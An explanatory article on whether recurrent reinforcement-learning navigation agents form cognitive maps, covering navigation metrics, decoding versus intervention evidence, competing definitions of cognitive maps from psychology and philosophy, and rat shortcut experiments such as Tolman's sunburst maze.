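# Do recurrent navigation agents build cognitive maps? What behaviour, decoding and intervention can show

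## Recurrent navigation agents and four claims about them

A recurrent navigation agent is a robot, or more often a simulated body, steered towards a goal by a neural network with memory. It has no floor plan and no built-in procedure for drawing one. It learns by trial and error in a set of training buildings, and the best agents then cross unfamiliar buildings almost as efficiently as if they had a floor plan. A map is only one of several possible explanations for this success, though some researchers conclude that such an agent must build one as it goes, something like the "cognitive maps" that psychologists have attributed to rats and people since the 1940s. Whether these agents have maps depends on how they work and on what "map" means beyond the ability to navigate.

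### Observation in, action out

The agent's life consists of short time steps. At each one its sensors deliver an observation, the network combines that observation with the memory left over from the step before, and the updated memory determines the next action. Researchers call this memory the hidden state. It is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. With o_t for the observation at step t, h_t for the hidden state and a_t for the action:

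h_t = f(o_t, h_{t-1}), and a_t = π(h_t)

Here f is the recurrent network and π is the policy, which turns the hidden state into an action. Since h_{t-1} was computed from o_{t-1} and h_{t-2}, and so on back to the start, the hidden state can in principle depend on everything the agent has sensed so far. How much it retains depends on f. Most of the agents discussed here use one of two standard designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) or the gated recurrent unit (GRU). An LSTM carries a second list of numbers alongside the hidden state and has learned gates that control how much old content to keep and how much new content to write. A GRU does much the same with a single list and fewer gates.

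Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) built a well-known example in *DD-PPO*. At each step, their simulated agent takes in a depth image, its previous action and the goal's position relative to its body. A two-layer LSTM processes these inputs and selects one of four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studies a physical robot that runs the same loop with a two-layer GRU, camera images and range readings, and 28 actions, each a combination of forward and turning speed.

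The weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside f and π, come from reinforcement learning: the agent acts, a reward follows, and the training algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable. In the DD-PPO work each step earned the reduction in walking distance to the goal, minus 0.01. A forward step straight along the shortest path therefore earned 0.24 and a turn on the spot cost 0.01, with a bonus at the end for arriving by a short route. Nothing in this reward mentions maps. (The simulator does need its own plan of the building to compute the walking distance, so training draws on a map that the agent never sees.)

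An agent can thus hold knowledge in its weights and in its hidden state. The weights stay fixed after training, so they are the same in every building. The hidden state starts blank in each episode (one attempt to reach a goal) and fills up as the episode proceeds. A map of an unfamiliar building could therefore only be in the hidden state. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, which mainly studies agents without sight, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) showed what an agent can do with its weights alone by training one in a single building with fixed coordinates. It reached every goal in that building and none in a new one.

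### The PointGoal task and its scores

Most of this research uses a task called PointGoal. The agent starts at a random spot in a building it has never visited, receives the goal as coordinates relative to that spot ("5 m north, 10 m east"), and has to get there without a map. The name and the usual scoring rules come from a working group's recommendations, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). An episode counts as a success only if the agent signals that it has finished when it is close enough to the goal, commonly within 0.2 m. Without this requirement, an agent that crossed the goal by chance would get credit for finding it.

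Success ignores how roundabout the path was, so the group added success weighted by path length, or SPL. For one episode,

SPL = S × d / max(d, l)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest walkable path from start to goal, and l is the length of the path the agent took. The maximum keeps the score from exceeding 1 when the agent stops a few centimetres short and so walks slightly less than d. (The appendix of the blind-agent paper prints "min" in place of "max". This is a slip: with "min", every success by a path at least as long as the shortest would score 1, and SPL could not fall to the 62.9% that the paper reports beside a success rate of 95.1%.)

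In a simple example, a corridor runs in a square around a solid block. Each side is 5 m long, and the corners are A (south-west), B (north-west), C (north-east) and D (south-east). The agent starts at A and has to reach C. It goes north, finds a shut door after 3 m, walks back to A, and then goes east to D and north to C, another 10 m. It has travelled 16 m where the shortest open path was 10 m, so its SPL is 10/16 = 0.625. If it had failed to stop at C, it would have scored 0.

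Published SPL figures are averages over many episodes. An average of 0.5 can mean perfect routes in half the episodes and failure in the rest, or success every time by paths twice as long as necessary. The working group expected 0.5 to be a good level in reasonably complex unseen buildings. A year later, the DD-PPO agent failed about one episode in a thousand and came within 3% of the shortest path. SPL also leaves out time, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that an agent can pause or pivot any number of times without lowering its score. Because SPL measures the path, agents that store quite different things in memory can get the same score.

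### Four claims

People who write that an agent "has learned a map" may be asserting any of four things:

1. **The navigation claim.** The agent navigates well: it reaches goals in unfamiliar buildings by reasonably short paths.
2. **The information claim.** Its hidden state carries spatial information, such as where the agent is or where it met a wall.
3. **The use claim.** The agent's actions depend on that stored information.
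4. **The map claim.** The information is organised as a layout of places, and the agent uses it as one, to find routes between whichever places it has to connect. (How much more the word should demand is a dispute of its own among cognitive scientists.)

The square corridor is enough to distinguish these claims. Suppose four agents each sense nearby walls and their own coordinates. Each walks once round the square with the door open. Then the door is shut, and each agent, keeping its hidden state, has to go from A to C twice.

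The first agent is a wall-follower. It keeps the wall on its left and stops when its coordinates match the goal's. It leaves A heading north, reaches the closed door, follows the wall back and round through D, and arrives at C after 16 m. It does the same on the second trip. Its SPL of 0.625 is above the working group's threshold for good navigation, and would have been a perfect 1 with the door open. The navigation claim is therefore true of this agent. The information claim is false, because the rule needs only the current observation and the hidden state could be all zeros.

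The wall-follower could also have a hidden state that carries information about its coordinates, simply because they are among the inputs the network combines at each step. A decoder, a separate model trained to predict a quantity from the hidden state, would then recover the agent's location. But the policy would still respond only to the wall on the left, so the agent would walk the same path if an experimenter overwrote the stored coordinates. This agent satisfies the information claim but not the use claim.

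This second case is less contrived than it looks. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a rat in a maze whose brain carries detailed, easily decodable information about the texture of the walls, which makes no difference to finding the food. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the gap formally. A system uses a quantity M if forcing M to one value gives a different distribution of outputs from forcing it to another:

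P(output | do(M = m1)) ≠ P(output | do(M = m2))

The "do" marks a value that an experimenter sets, rather than one that merely occurs. The paper includes the proposition that a decoder can recover M from a system even if this inequality never holds for that system. With a navigation agent, the experimenter has to change the memory without changing what the agent senses. Carrying the agent to another room would also change what it senses, and its behaviour might change for that reason alone.

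*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports that a drone agent with an LSTM got through training stages at which an agent without memory stalled, and that linear decoders recovered the aircraft's own position from the LSTM's hidden state with scores of 0.80 to 0.86. These results show that memory helps and that it contains position, two claims that are easily confused, but they don't show that the stored position is what helps.

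The third agent stores a single fact after its first trip: at A, north failed, so take east. On the second trip it turns east at once and walks 10 m. If an experimenter changes the entry to "east failed", the agent sets off north. This agent uses spatial information, but its one entry concerns A and doesn't help it get from D to B. The two routes from D are equally long if the shut door is ignored, so half the time the agent will head west towards the door.

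Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation*, made a similar distinction for a walking robot without cameras. A robot that bumps into a wall, backs off and walks on has recovered from the collision, but it may still take the same blocked branch when it returns to the junction. Their test for route memory compares two runs in which the robot's present physical situation is the same and only the history of contacts differs. To pass, the robot must shift its choice in the direction that fits the history. In their simulated mazes, an ordinary GRU agent re-entered the blocked branch at a rate of 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an agent trained to keep a separate record of contacts.

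Evidence for the use claim should show that behaviour changes in a way that fits the content of what was changed, because scrambling a hidden state will usually disrupt an agent somehow, whatever the state encodes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk. That person is not using the map's information about the streets.

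In the fourth agent, the hidden state records that corners A and C each connect to B and D. When the agent finds the door shut, it deletes the link between A and B, which corrects every route that would have used that link. The agent now goes from A to B through D and C, and from D to B through C, though it has never had to make either trip with the door shut. To establish that a real network works this way, researchers must do more than show that some stored quantity affects behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists two further steps: finding out what job a component does, and finding out how components with different jobs depend on one another. For a map, that would mean showing which part of the memory represents a place, which represents a connection, and how the network uses both to choose a route.

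### Capability, mechanism and the changed building

The navigation claim is a capability claim. It concerns what the agent can do, so anyone can test it by setting tasks and scoring the results. The use claim and the map claim are mechanistic claims. Both concern which internal structure produces the behaviour, and the map claim also concerns how it does so. The information claim falls between these two kinds, because it concerns what information the network contains but leaves open whether that information affects behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly divides evidence about machine cognition into behavioural, representational and mechanistic evidence, and judges mechanistic evidence to be the strongest kind but currently scarce.

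The difference matters to anyone who must predict what an agent will do after a building changes, for example when a hospital closes a corridor. With the door open, the wall-follower and the map-holder both walk 10 m and score 1. They may also behave the same on the first trip after the door shuts, because a map-holder that has not yet found the door shut can also set off north and walk 16 m. Their routes differ on the second trip and on every later trip whose old route ran through the door. A capability result supports predictions for conditions like those of the test. Predicting behaviour under other conditions requires either tests under those conditions or a correct account of the mechanism.

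How a real agent navigates is seldom obvious from its score. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues suggested that their near-perfect agent exploits statistical regularities in the floor plans of homes and offices. If so, it should perform worse in a building with an unusual layout, however well it does in ordinary ones. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained GRU agents to forage in large simulated arenas and found that narrowing an agent's field of view substantially changed its behaviour in ways its final performance did not reveal.

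Knowing that there is a map is not enough either, because the map may be wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state, on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time, but this fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random detours. The maps they reconstructed from the models' output had impossible streets and flyovers, and they concluded that the models were very far from having recovered Manhattan's real street plan.

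Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the internals of a sister model, trained on random walks through the same streets, and found a highly faithful map. When they shifted the model's encoded position to another intersection, its next move changed to match. When they removed an internal signal for the direction of the goal, the model still made legal turns but had severe trouble reaching distant destinations. Despite this map, the model made an illegal move on about a quarter of its rides under forced detours. The map was intact, but the model failed to track its own position on it, because on long and unusual routes the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for wrong intersections interfered with it. So the map claim does not guarantee the navigation claim, and predicting how an agent will cope with a closed corridor requires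 knowing how reliably it locates itself on its map as well as whether it has one.

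## What cognitive scientists mean by a cognitive map

The fourth agent in the square corridor remembers four corners and which of them connect, but no distances, directions or coordinates. Some cognitive scientists would say that it has a cognitive map. Others would say that it has a graph and would need more for a map, and a few would stop using the term. Dhein (2023) collected published opinions of the idea, which range from the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's "an unwarranted exercise of anthropomorphism" to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's "one of the most important neuroscientific results in recent decades". These opinions differ partly because researchers use the same term for several things.

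### Tolman's strip maps and comprehensive maps

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 to explain how rats learn mazes. A hungry rat that runs the same maze every day enters fewer blind alleys each time, until it goes straight to the food. Tolman's opponents explained this by stimulus-response connections. In their account, the sights and smells at a junction trigger a turn, and learning strengthens the connections that lead to food and weakens those that lead into blind alleys. Tolman compared this account to a telephone switchboard that puts calls from the sense organs straight through to the muscles. He thought the brain was more like a map control room, where incoming signals are combined into a tentative map that determines what the rat does.

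An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt shows what Tolman meant by a cognitive map. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. They made two runs to each side every day for a week, and their only reward was returning to a cage with other rats. The experimenters then made some rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats mostly went left and the thirsty ones mostly went right. Both turns had led to the same reward during training, so a stronger connection to one turn cannot explain the choice. Tolman concluded that the rats had acquired a cognitive map in which food was on the left and water was on the right.

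That map is very small, with two entries and one junction. Tolman also used the term for rats that, in an insoluble task, chose right-hand doors for a while, then left-hand doors, then dark ones. Having a cognitive map in his sense is therefore a modest achievement, but he also distinguished narrow maps from broad ones, which demand more of the animal. A narrow map, or strip map, connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path. A broad, or comprehensive, map covers a wider area, so an animal that starts from somewhere new, or finds its usual path blocked, can still pick a suitable route. Either kind may be wrong, and Tolman added that the difference between them appears only when something in the environment changes.

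An agent that had memorised one route through a building would therefore have a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, specifically a strip map. Later writers often overlook this. In *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, the biologist Bennett (1996) treated the ability to take novel shortcuts as the essential feature of Tolman's concept, but only comprehensive maps provide that ability. *Re-charting Tolman's cognitive maps* notes that psychologists who study animal navigation regularly cite Tolman's 1948 paper as their founding text, though their work comes from a separate revival of the term.

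### O'Keefe and Nadel's map of places

The revival began with the neuroscientist John O'Keefe, who found neurons in the rat hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings. He called them place cells. In a 1978 book, he and the psychologist Lynn Nadel argued that the hippocampus contains a cognitive map. In a summary of the book for other researchers, they remarked that Tolman had used the notion in "a rather loose and ill-defined way" (O'Keefe and Nadel, 1979).

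O'Keefe and Nadel's own version starts from two ways of describing where something is. If a red ball and a blue ball lie on a billiard table, the red ball may be to the left of the blue one when seen from one side of the table and to the right when seen from the opposite side. Walking around the table changes the balls' egocentric positions, which are relative to the observer's body, but not their allocentric positions, which are relative to the table and the room. The senses provide egocentric information. O'Keefe and Nadel proposed that the brain also has an allocentric system, whose frame of reference stays fixed as the animal moves.

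In their account, a map consists of representations of places, joined by rules that stand for the distances and directions between them. Two or three stimuli in a distinctive arrangement are enough to identify a place. Most places have many such sets of stimuli, so the animal can still tell where it is after a landmark disappears. The animal learns the distances and directions from its own movements as it explores. With this map it can work out its position, record where food or danger lies, notice that a place has changed, and take any available route to another place, even one it cannot currently perceive.

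O'Keefe and Nadel contrast this with two simpler strategies. In guidance, the animal approaches a cue or stays a certain distance from it ("follow that car"). A beacon is a cue at the goal. In orientation, the animal makes a specified movement when it meets a cue ("turn right 90° at the corner"). A stored route is a sequence of such instructions.

An animal can follow a complex route without a map by heading for one landmark after another. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone (2025), in *The Map's Design*, describe a squirrel that reaches an apple tree by heading for a brick house, then a tin shed, then a wooden fence. Mackintosh (2002), in *Do not ask whether they have a cognitive map*, points out that a rat could get through a long maze full of dead ends in the same way, by always approaching whatever it had learned to associate most closely in time with the reward. An ordered list of landmarks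 records their sequence but not where they lie relative to one another. If the shed burns down, the squirrel may have no instruction for getting from the house to the fence, whereas an animal with a map could still find the way.

The two systems should also learn differently. O'Keefe and Nadel held that a cue enters the map all at once, when the animal attends to it, while route learning builds up a little with each repetition. (Bennett's summary swaps the two.)

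To meet this definition, an agent must be able to start anywhere in a building it has explored, work out where it is from what it can see, and find a way to any other place it knows. A PointGoal episode has one start and one goal, so a perfect score would not show that the agent can do any of this.

Many neuroscientists regard place cells, grid cells and head-direction cells together as the physical form of the cognitive map, which makes the definition harder to apply to artificial agents. A place cell, found in the hippocampus, typically fires in one region of an enclosure. Grid cells were discovered later in the entorhinal cortex, which passes signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many points in a regular triangular lattice across the whole floor, and many neuroscientists think these cells are a likely basis for keeping track of movement. Head-direction cells fire when the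 head points a certain way, wherever the animal is.

A recurrent agent has no hippocampus, so anyone who applies O'Keefe and Nadel's definition to one must either drop the anatomy and keep the layout of places, or look for artificial units that behave like place cells. One reason to drop the anatomy is that the hippocampus isn't only spatial. Mackintosh considered it misleading to call it simply the site of a map, because damage to it also disrupts learning with no obvious spatial content, such as a rabbit learning to blink at a signal that comes shortly before a puff of air. *How to build a cognitive map* (Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues, 2022) also notes that place cells can respond to a particular part of a range of sound frequencies when frequency matters to the task.

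### Path integration and Gallistel's broad definition

O'Keefe and Nadel paid little attention to path integration, the summing of one's own movements to keep track of position. Gallistel (2000) explains it by way of a ship. A ship that makes 5 knots on a north-easterly course for half an hour is 2.5 nautical miles north-east of where it was, and a navigator who adds up such displacements always knows the ship's position relative to port. With p for position, v for velocity and Δt for the time between readings:

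p_t = p_{t-1} + v_t Δt

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander for more than a kilometre over featureless salt pans and then run home in a straight line. The line crosses ground they have never covered, but following it requires no knowledge of any place other than the nest. Similarly, an agent that has gone 5 m north and 5 m east in the square corridor needs to store only two numbers, its running total of (5, 5). If the block in the middle were removed, reversing that total would take the agent 7.1 m south-west, straight back to its start.

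In *Navigating space and the developing mind*, Németh, Stojić and Nadasdy (2025) argue that researchers often mistake shortcuts of this kind for evidence of a cognitive map. They add that path integration can run in either an egocentric or an allocentric frame, so evidence of path integration doesn't establish that the navigator has an allocentric frame.

Path integration accumulates errors. A 5° error in heading puts a traveller almost 9 m off course after 100 m, and the traveller can't detect this from the running total. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone's squirrel loses track of its position altogether when it darts and weaves to escape a predator. To find the tree again, it has to work out its position from landmarks, which Gallistel calls piloting, and this requires a record of where the landmarks are.

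Gallistel proposed that animals use path integration to build a map of landmarks. According to *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals*, the animal combines its own position in an earth-centred frame with the landmark's position relative to its body. Suppose path integration puts an animal 3 m north of its nest, at (0, 3), facing east, and it sees a rock 2 m ahead and 1 m to the left. Ahead is east and left is north, so the rock is at (0, 3) + (2, 1) = (2, 4). If the animal does this for every landmark it passes, it can locate them all in one set of coordinates, even if it never saw them all together.

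Partial versions of this scheme are hard to classify. An animal that remembers only the vectors from its nest to two feeding sites, (0, 5) and (5, 0), can subtract one from the other and fly directly between the sites for the first time. Some biologists have explained honeybees' shortcuts this way, as an alternative to a map. But Jacobs and Menzel (2014), in *Navigation outside of the box*, observe that vector addition may be simple arithmetic on a few remembered trips or an operation on a cognitive map, and the flight path may not reveal which. An agent that had such vectors for every place it knew, all in a common frame, and could correct its estimate of its own position from landmarks would seem to have everything a map provides.

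Gallistel's 1990 definition of a cognitive map is much broader than his account of how animals build one. As Bennett quotes it, a cognitive map is a record in the central nervous system of large-scale geometric relations among surfaces, "used to plan movements through the environment". The map may be Euclidean, which preserves distances and angles, topological, which preserves only which places connect, or affine or projective, which fall in between. Gallistel concluded that all animals have Euclidean maps, though those of "lower" animals contain less.

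Bennett objected that a cognitive map in Gallistel's sense is any representation of space, so that even an animal following a route would have one. But his paraphrase leaves out the words about planning, so the wall-follower that stores coordinates but never uses them would meet Bennett's version of the definition and not Gallistel's. Gallistel's definition is still easy to meet, because for geometric information it makes the map claim little more than the use claim. The fourth agent's list of connected corners would count as a cognitive map, since it is a topological map.

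### Graphs without coordinates

Other researchers call that list a cognitive graph and consider it a rival to a map. According to Whittington and colleagues, a navigator that has only an identifier and a list of neighbours for each place must search from neighbour to neighbour to find the shortest route, and must add a new identifier and new links for each new place. With coordinates, it can find the direction to the goal at once by subtracting the start from the goal, and new places fit into the existing frame. They liken place cells to identifiers and grid cells to coordinates, so the brain may well use both.

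A graph captures some things better than coordinates do. Two towns on either side of a mountain may be 3 km apart in a straight line but an hour apart by road, and the road link is what matters to a driver. A graph also supports detours, such as the fourth agent's routes around the shut door, but it can't provide a direct route between places it doesn't link.

The psychologist William Warren has proposed an intermediate case, a graph with labels for the rough length of each link and the angle between links. These labels need not agree with one another. Suppose an agent records right angles at all four corners of the corridor, 5 m for three of the sides and 7 m for the fourth. No flat coordinate map can fit these figures, because a walk round the loop would end 2 m from where it began. A labelled graph can still store them, and an agent could add up the labels along a path to roughly estimate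 a shortcut. An agent with such a graph should make errors that no single consistent map could produce, however distorted. Michael Peer, Russell Epstein and colleagues have argued that people may form both maps and graphs, depending on the environment and the task.

### The successor representation, or predictive map

An agent with a plain graph still has to search for each route. The successor representation, which comes from reinforcement learning, does much of this work in advance. For every pair of places it records how much time the agent can expect to spend in one of them if it starts from the other, giving less weight to visits further in the future. Let T be the table of probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The powers of T give the probabilities after two steps, three steps and so on, and adding them up gives

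M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = (I - γT)^-1

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for being in the starting place at step zero. (Multiplying the long sum by I - γT cancels every term but I, hence the inverse.)

An agent moves at random among three places in a row, A, B and C. From A or C it has to step to B, and from B it steps to A or C with probability one half each. With γ = 0.5, M is as follows.

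| Starting from | Expected visits to A | Expected visits to B | Expected visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The agent multiplies M by the list of rewards to get the value of each place. A reward of 12 at C gives A a value of 2, B a value of 4 and C a value of 14. The agent then only has to step to the neighbour with the higher value. If the reward moves to A, the same M gives values of 14, 4 and 2, so an agent at B turns round without learning anything more about the layout. In this respect it behaves like Tolman's rats, which went left or right depending on what they currently needed.

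The successor representation adapts less well to a new obstacle. When a door shuts between B and C, T changes but the stored M does not, so an agent at A still values a reward at C that it can no longer reach. M also depends on the agent's habits. Suppose the agent learned M on trips that always ran from A through B to C and ended there. The row for B would then be 0, 1 and 0.5, with 0 for A because no trip led from B to A. An agent at B would therefore assign no value to a reward at A, one step away. Whittington and colleagues treat this dependence on past behaviour as a prominent weakness of the successor representation.

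Neuroscientists became interested in M because it resembles recordings from the brain. The values in the column for C (0.17, 0.33 and 1.17) are highest at C and fall with distance, much as a place cell's firing does. Whittington and colleagues recount that Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues noticed this likeness in 2017 and also found that the eigenvectors of M (patterns that the matrix rescales without changing their shape) resemble grid cells. Units that look like place cells could therefore belong to a table of predictions that contains no coordinates.

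### Whether to keep the term

Bennett wanted researchers to stop using the term "cognitive map". He argued that its definitions contradict one another, and that on the stricter definition nobody had shown any animal to have one. He wrote that researchers must rule out three simpler explanations before taking a shortcut as evidence of a map: that the animal has taken the path before, that it is using path integration, or that it recognises a familiar landmark near the goal from a new angle and heads for it. He reviewed the claims for insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans and found none for which researchers had ruled out all three.

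This argument is about proof and leaves open whether animals have maps. Its conclusion depends on treating the alternative explanations as simpler. Jacobs and Menzel reply that without knowing how nervous systems carry out these alternatives, we can call them different but not simpler. Part of Bennett's challenge is easy to meet with simulated agents, because we can check whether a path is new from a log of every step. Experiments still have to rule out path integration and familiar landmarks as explanations.

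Mackintosh complained instead that animals find their way by many mechanisms, and that attributing them all to a cognitive map doesn't explain any of them. He said a real map would let an animal that had travelled only the separate legs from A to B, B to C and C to D deduce the distance and direction from A to D. Similarly, a person who has used a city map to go from A to D by way of B and C can also read off the direct route. An animal that had only linked each local scene to the next, in the order it met them, could not work out the direct route.

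He also doubted that learning a layout differs in kind from ordinary association. In conditioning experiments, an animal that can already predict a reward from one signal learns little about a second signal added later, an effect known as blocking. Rats show it with landmarks too. O'Keefe and Nadel's account gives no reason to expect this, because any cue the animal attends to should go straight into the map. Mackintosh took these results as good reason to reject the claim that learning a layout must involve a separate mapping system, but he acknowledged contrary evidence. When John Pearce and colleagues trained rats to find a platform in a triangular pool, a beacon on the platform did not interfere with their learning where the platform lay relative to the pool's shape.

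Some critics reject the metaphor itself. Nautilus' *There's No Homunculus In Our Brain Who Guides Us* reports the neuroscientist Richard Morris's worry that maps are things people look at, so a map in the brain seems to require a little person inside to read it. The same article describes an experiment by the psychologist Harry Heft, who filmed a drive of just under a mile with nine turns. Viewers who saw only the transitions, where a corner or the crest of a hill hides what comes next, later found their way along the route better than those who saw only the open vistas and those who saw the whole film. Heft concluded that people learn a route as a sequence of transitions. But his participants only had to retrace the route they had seen, and a strip map or a chain of landmarks would be enough for that. The result has little bearing on how people choose a route they haven't learned.

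Researchers who keep the term mostly do so because it groups abilities they want to explain together. For Whittington and colleagues, a cognitive map organises knowledge so that an animal can behave flexibly and apply what it knows to new situations. This definition covers family trees and social hierarchies as well as mazes. They value that breadth because one theory might then explain why similar cells turn up in both spatial and non-spatial domains. Epstein and colleagues (2017) defended the concept for human navigation by dividing it into three functions: representing positions, anchoring them to landmarks, and planning routes. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a cognitive map as something close to a world model of space, which supports self-localisation and mental planning.

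Jacobs and Menzel note that researchers who study behaviour argue over whether cognitive maps exist, but neuroscientists rarely do. They too keep the term but redefine it as a combination of a "bearing map", made from directional cues, and a "sketch map", made from the positions of landmarks. They expect flexible shortcuts to be rare in the laboratory because a small test room has few of the extended cues that a bearing map requires. Mackintosh's objection is strongest against the broadest of these definitions. Epstein's definition is easier to defend because researchers can test for each of the three jobs separately.

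### What philosophers add

The philosopher Michael Rescorla distinguishes a loose and a strict sense of "cognitive map". In the loose sense, it is any mental representation of geometric features of the environment, which is close to Gallistel's definition. In the strict sense, it must have the same basic representational properties as an ordinary paper map. A hidden state that encodes location would satisfy the loose sense if the encoding counts as a representation. To satisfy the strict sense, the hidden state would also have to represent places as parts of a common layout.

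In a 2018 book, Shea explains how a layout could function as a map without anyone to look at it. In a structural representation, as he defines it, relations among the parts stand for relations among the things they represent. A correspondence between the two sets of relations is not enough, because one can always be found. Four arbitrary numbers can be paired with the four corners of the corridor, and some relation among the numbers will always match the way the corners connect. The system must also exploit the correspondence, which means that its processing is sensitive to the relation among the parts and that this sensitivity helps it do its task. Shea's main example is place cells. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, even when the animal is standing still, and he argues that rats use the resulting sequences to choose a route. On this account, the rest of the rat's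 brain uses the map, so no observer is needed.

Two agents with identical memories illustrate the condition. Each stores a short list of numbers, or code, for every corner, and corners that are close together in the corridor have codes that are numerically close. The first agent consults a table of instructions such as "at A, with C as the goal, go north". It needs to tell the codes apart, but the distances between them don't affect its choices. The second agent compares the codes for the neighbouring corners with the code for the goal and heads for the neighbour whose code is closest. If an experimenter shifts the code for C a little towards the code for D, the second agent will go by way of D, while the first will still go north. A decoder would recover the same layout from both memories, and both agents use what they store, but only the second uses the distances in that layout to choose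 where to go.

Shea's condition does not require coordinates. An agent that finds routes by searching a stored list of links exploits a correspondence between those links and the passages in the building, so its graph is a structural representation. Whether the graph is also a map in Rescorla's strict sense depends partly on whether an underground railway diagram counts as an ordinary map.

The table compares the main definitions and rivals. "Open" means that the definition does not settle the matter.

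| Definition or rival | Coordinates or metric layout | Allocentric frame | Self-localisation from any start | Use for new goals | Commitment to particular cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolman, strip map | No | Open | No | No | No |
| Tolman, comprehensive map | Open | Open | Yes, within the mapped area | Yes | No |
| O'Keefe and Nadel | Yes, distances and directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the hippocampus |
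| Gallistel, broad sense | No, connections can suffice | Open | No | Open, but it must serve planning | No |
| Rescorla, strict sense | Yes, as on an ordinary map | Yes | Open | Open | No |
| Shea, structural representation | No, any relation the system exploits | Open | Open | Open | No |
| Path integration | Yes, but only for the navigator's own position | Open | No | No, only a return to the start | No |
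| Cognitive graph | No, though links may have rough lengths and angles | No | Only at places it recognises | Yes, along known links | No |
| Successor representation | No | No | Only at places it recognises | Yes, if past behaviour covered the way there | No, though its entries resemble place cells |

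## Shortcut tests in animals and people

Researchers have long treated a shortcut, a direct path the animal has never travelled between two known places, as the standard sign of a cognitive map. But animals can find shortcuts without a map, and most attempts by other laboratories to replicate the most famous demonstration have failed.

### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published that demonstration in 1946. They trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, enter an alley on the far side, and follow a path that turned left, right and right again before a long straight stretch to food. A desk lamp behind the food shone down this last stretch and was the only light in the room. After each rat had made five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the alley a short way in and added 18 paths that fanned out from the table. Path 6 led almost directly to where the food had been.

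Three rats never chose a path. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) took path 6, and 9 took the next most popular path. The experimenters left the six leftmost paths out of the count, so the chance rate for each remaining path was one in twelve (8.3%). They concluded that the rats had learned where the food was and worked out the shortest way there.

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes details from the original report that textbooks tend to omit. A choice counted only when a rat ran to the end of a path, 1.83 m away. Before that, every rat tried the blocked alley and looked into several other paths. The rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose, and none took less than 85 seconds, which is slow for an animal using a map to pick the direct route. The experimenters did not count choices of six paths, all of which led away from the food, and they gave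 any rat that chose one a second choice, so the scoring favoured paths towards the food.

The lamp is the best-known flaw in the design. A rat that used the light as a beacon and walked towards it would have ended up near the food. Tolman and his colleagues replied that the lamp's reflector pointed down the old path and that few rats chose the paths on either side of path 6, although those paths also faced the light. But the rats had minutes to look around, and they could have picked the path whose view best matched the one they remembered.

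### The replications

Duvelle and Grieves collected every published experiment with the maze, 47 of them in 13 studies, including the original. The subjects were mostly rats, with some squirrel monkeys and people. The shortcut was the most frequent choice, at a rate above chance, in only 17% of the experiments (about eight). Ties between the shortcut and another kind of path counted as shortcuts, which inflates this figure. In 32% of the experiments the subjects preferred a path right beside the blocked alley, and in 26% they had no preference. In the rest, they favoured the outermost paths, a path towards or away from a light, or a path with no notable feature.

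The successes are also weaker than the count suggests. One involved four blind rats. In another, by Carolyn Harley, 12 of 17 rats took the shortcut, but the shortcut was also one of the two paths beside the old alley. In Harley's next experiment, only 15 of 34 rats took the shortcut, and most of the others took the path on the alley's other side. A rat that had learned to leave the table in a particular direction would behave this way even if it didn't know where the food was. Rats kept choosing the paths beside the old alley even in mazes where those paths led away from the food.

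Across all the experiments, Duvelle and Grieves found no sign that the rats were trying to rejoin their usual path beyond the obstacle, which the psychologist David Olton had pointed out might be a sensible response to a blocked path. In most versions of the maze, one of the two neighbouring paths is more likely to cross the old route, so rats with this plan should have preferred it, but they showed no such preference.

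The lamp prevents the original experiment from serving as proof, but it is a poor explanation of what rats do. Several laboratories moved the light between training and test, and their rats did not follow it. In one circular version, a single path led to both the light and the food, but most rats went the opposite way, beside the old alley. Subjects headed for a light more often than chance in only 6% of the experiments, all of which tested people. Two laboratories closely copied Tolman's apparatus and training schedule but saw no shortcuts, and no one has explained why his rats did so well.

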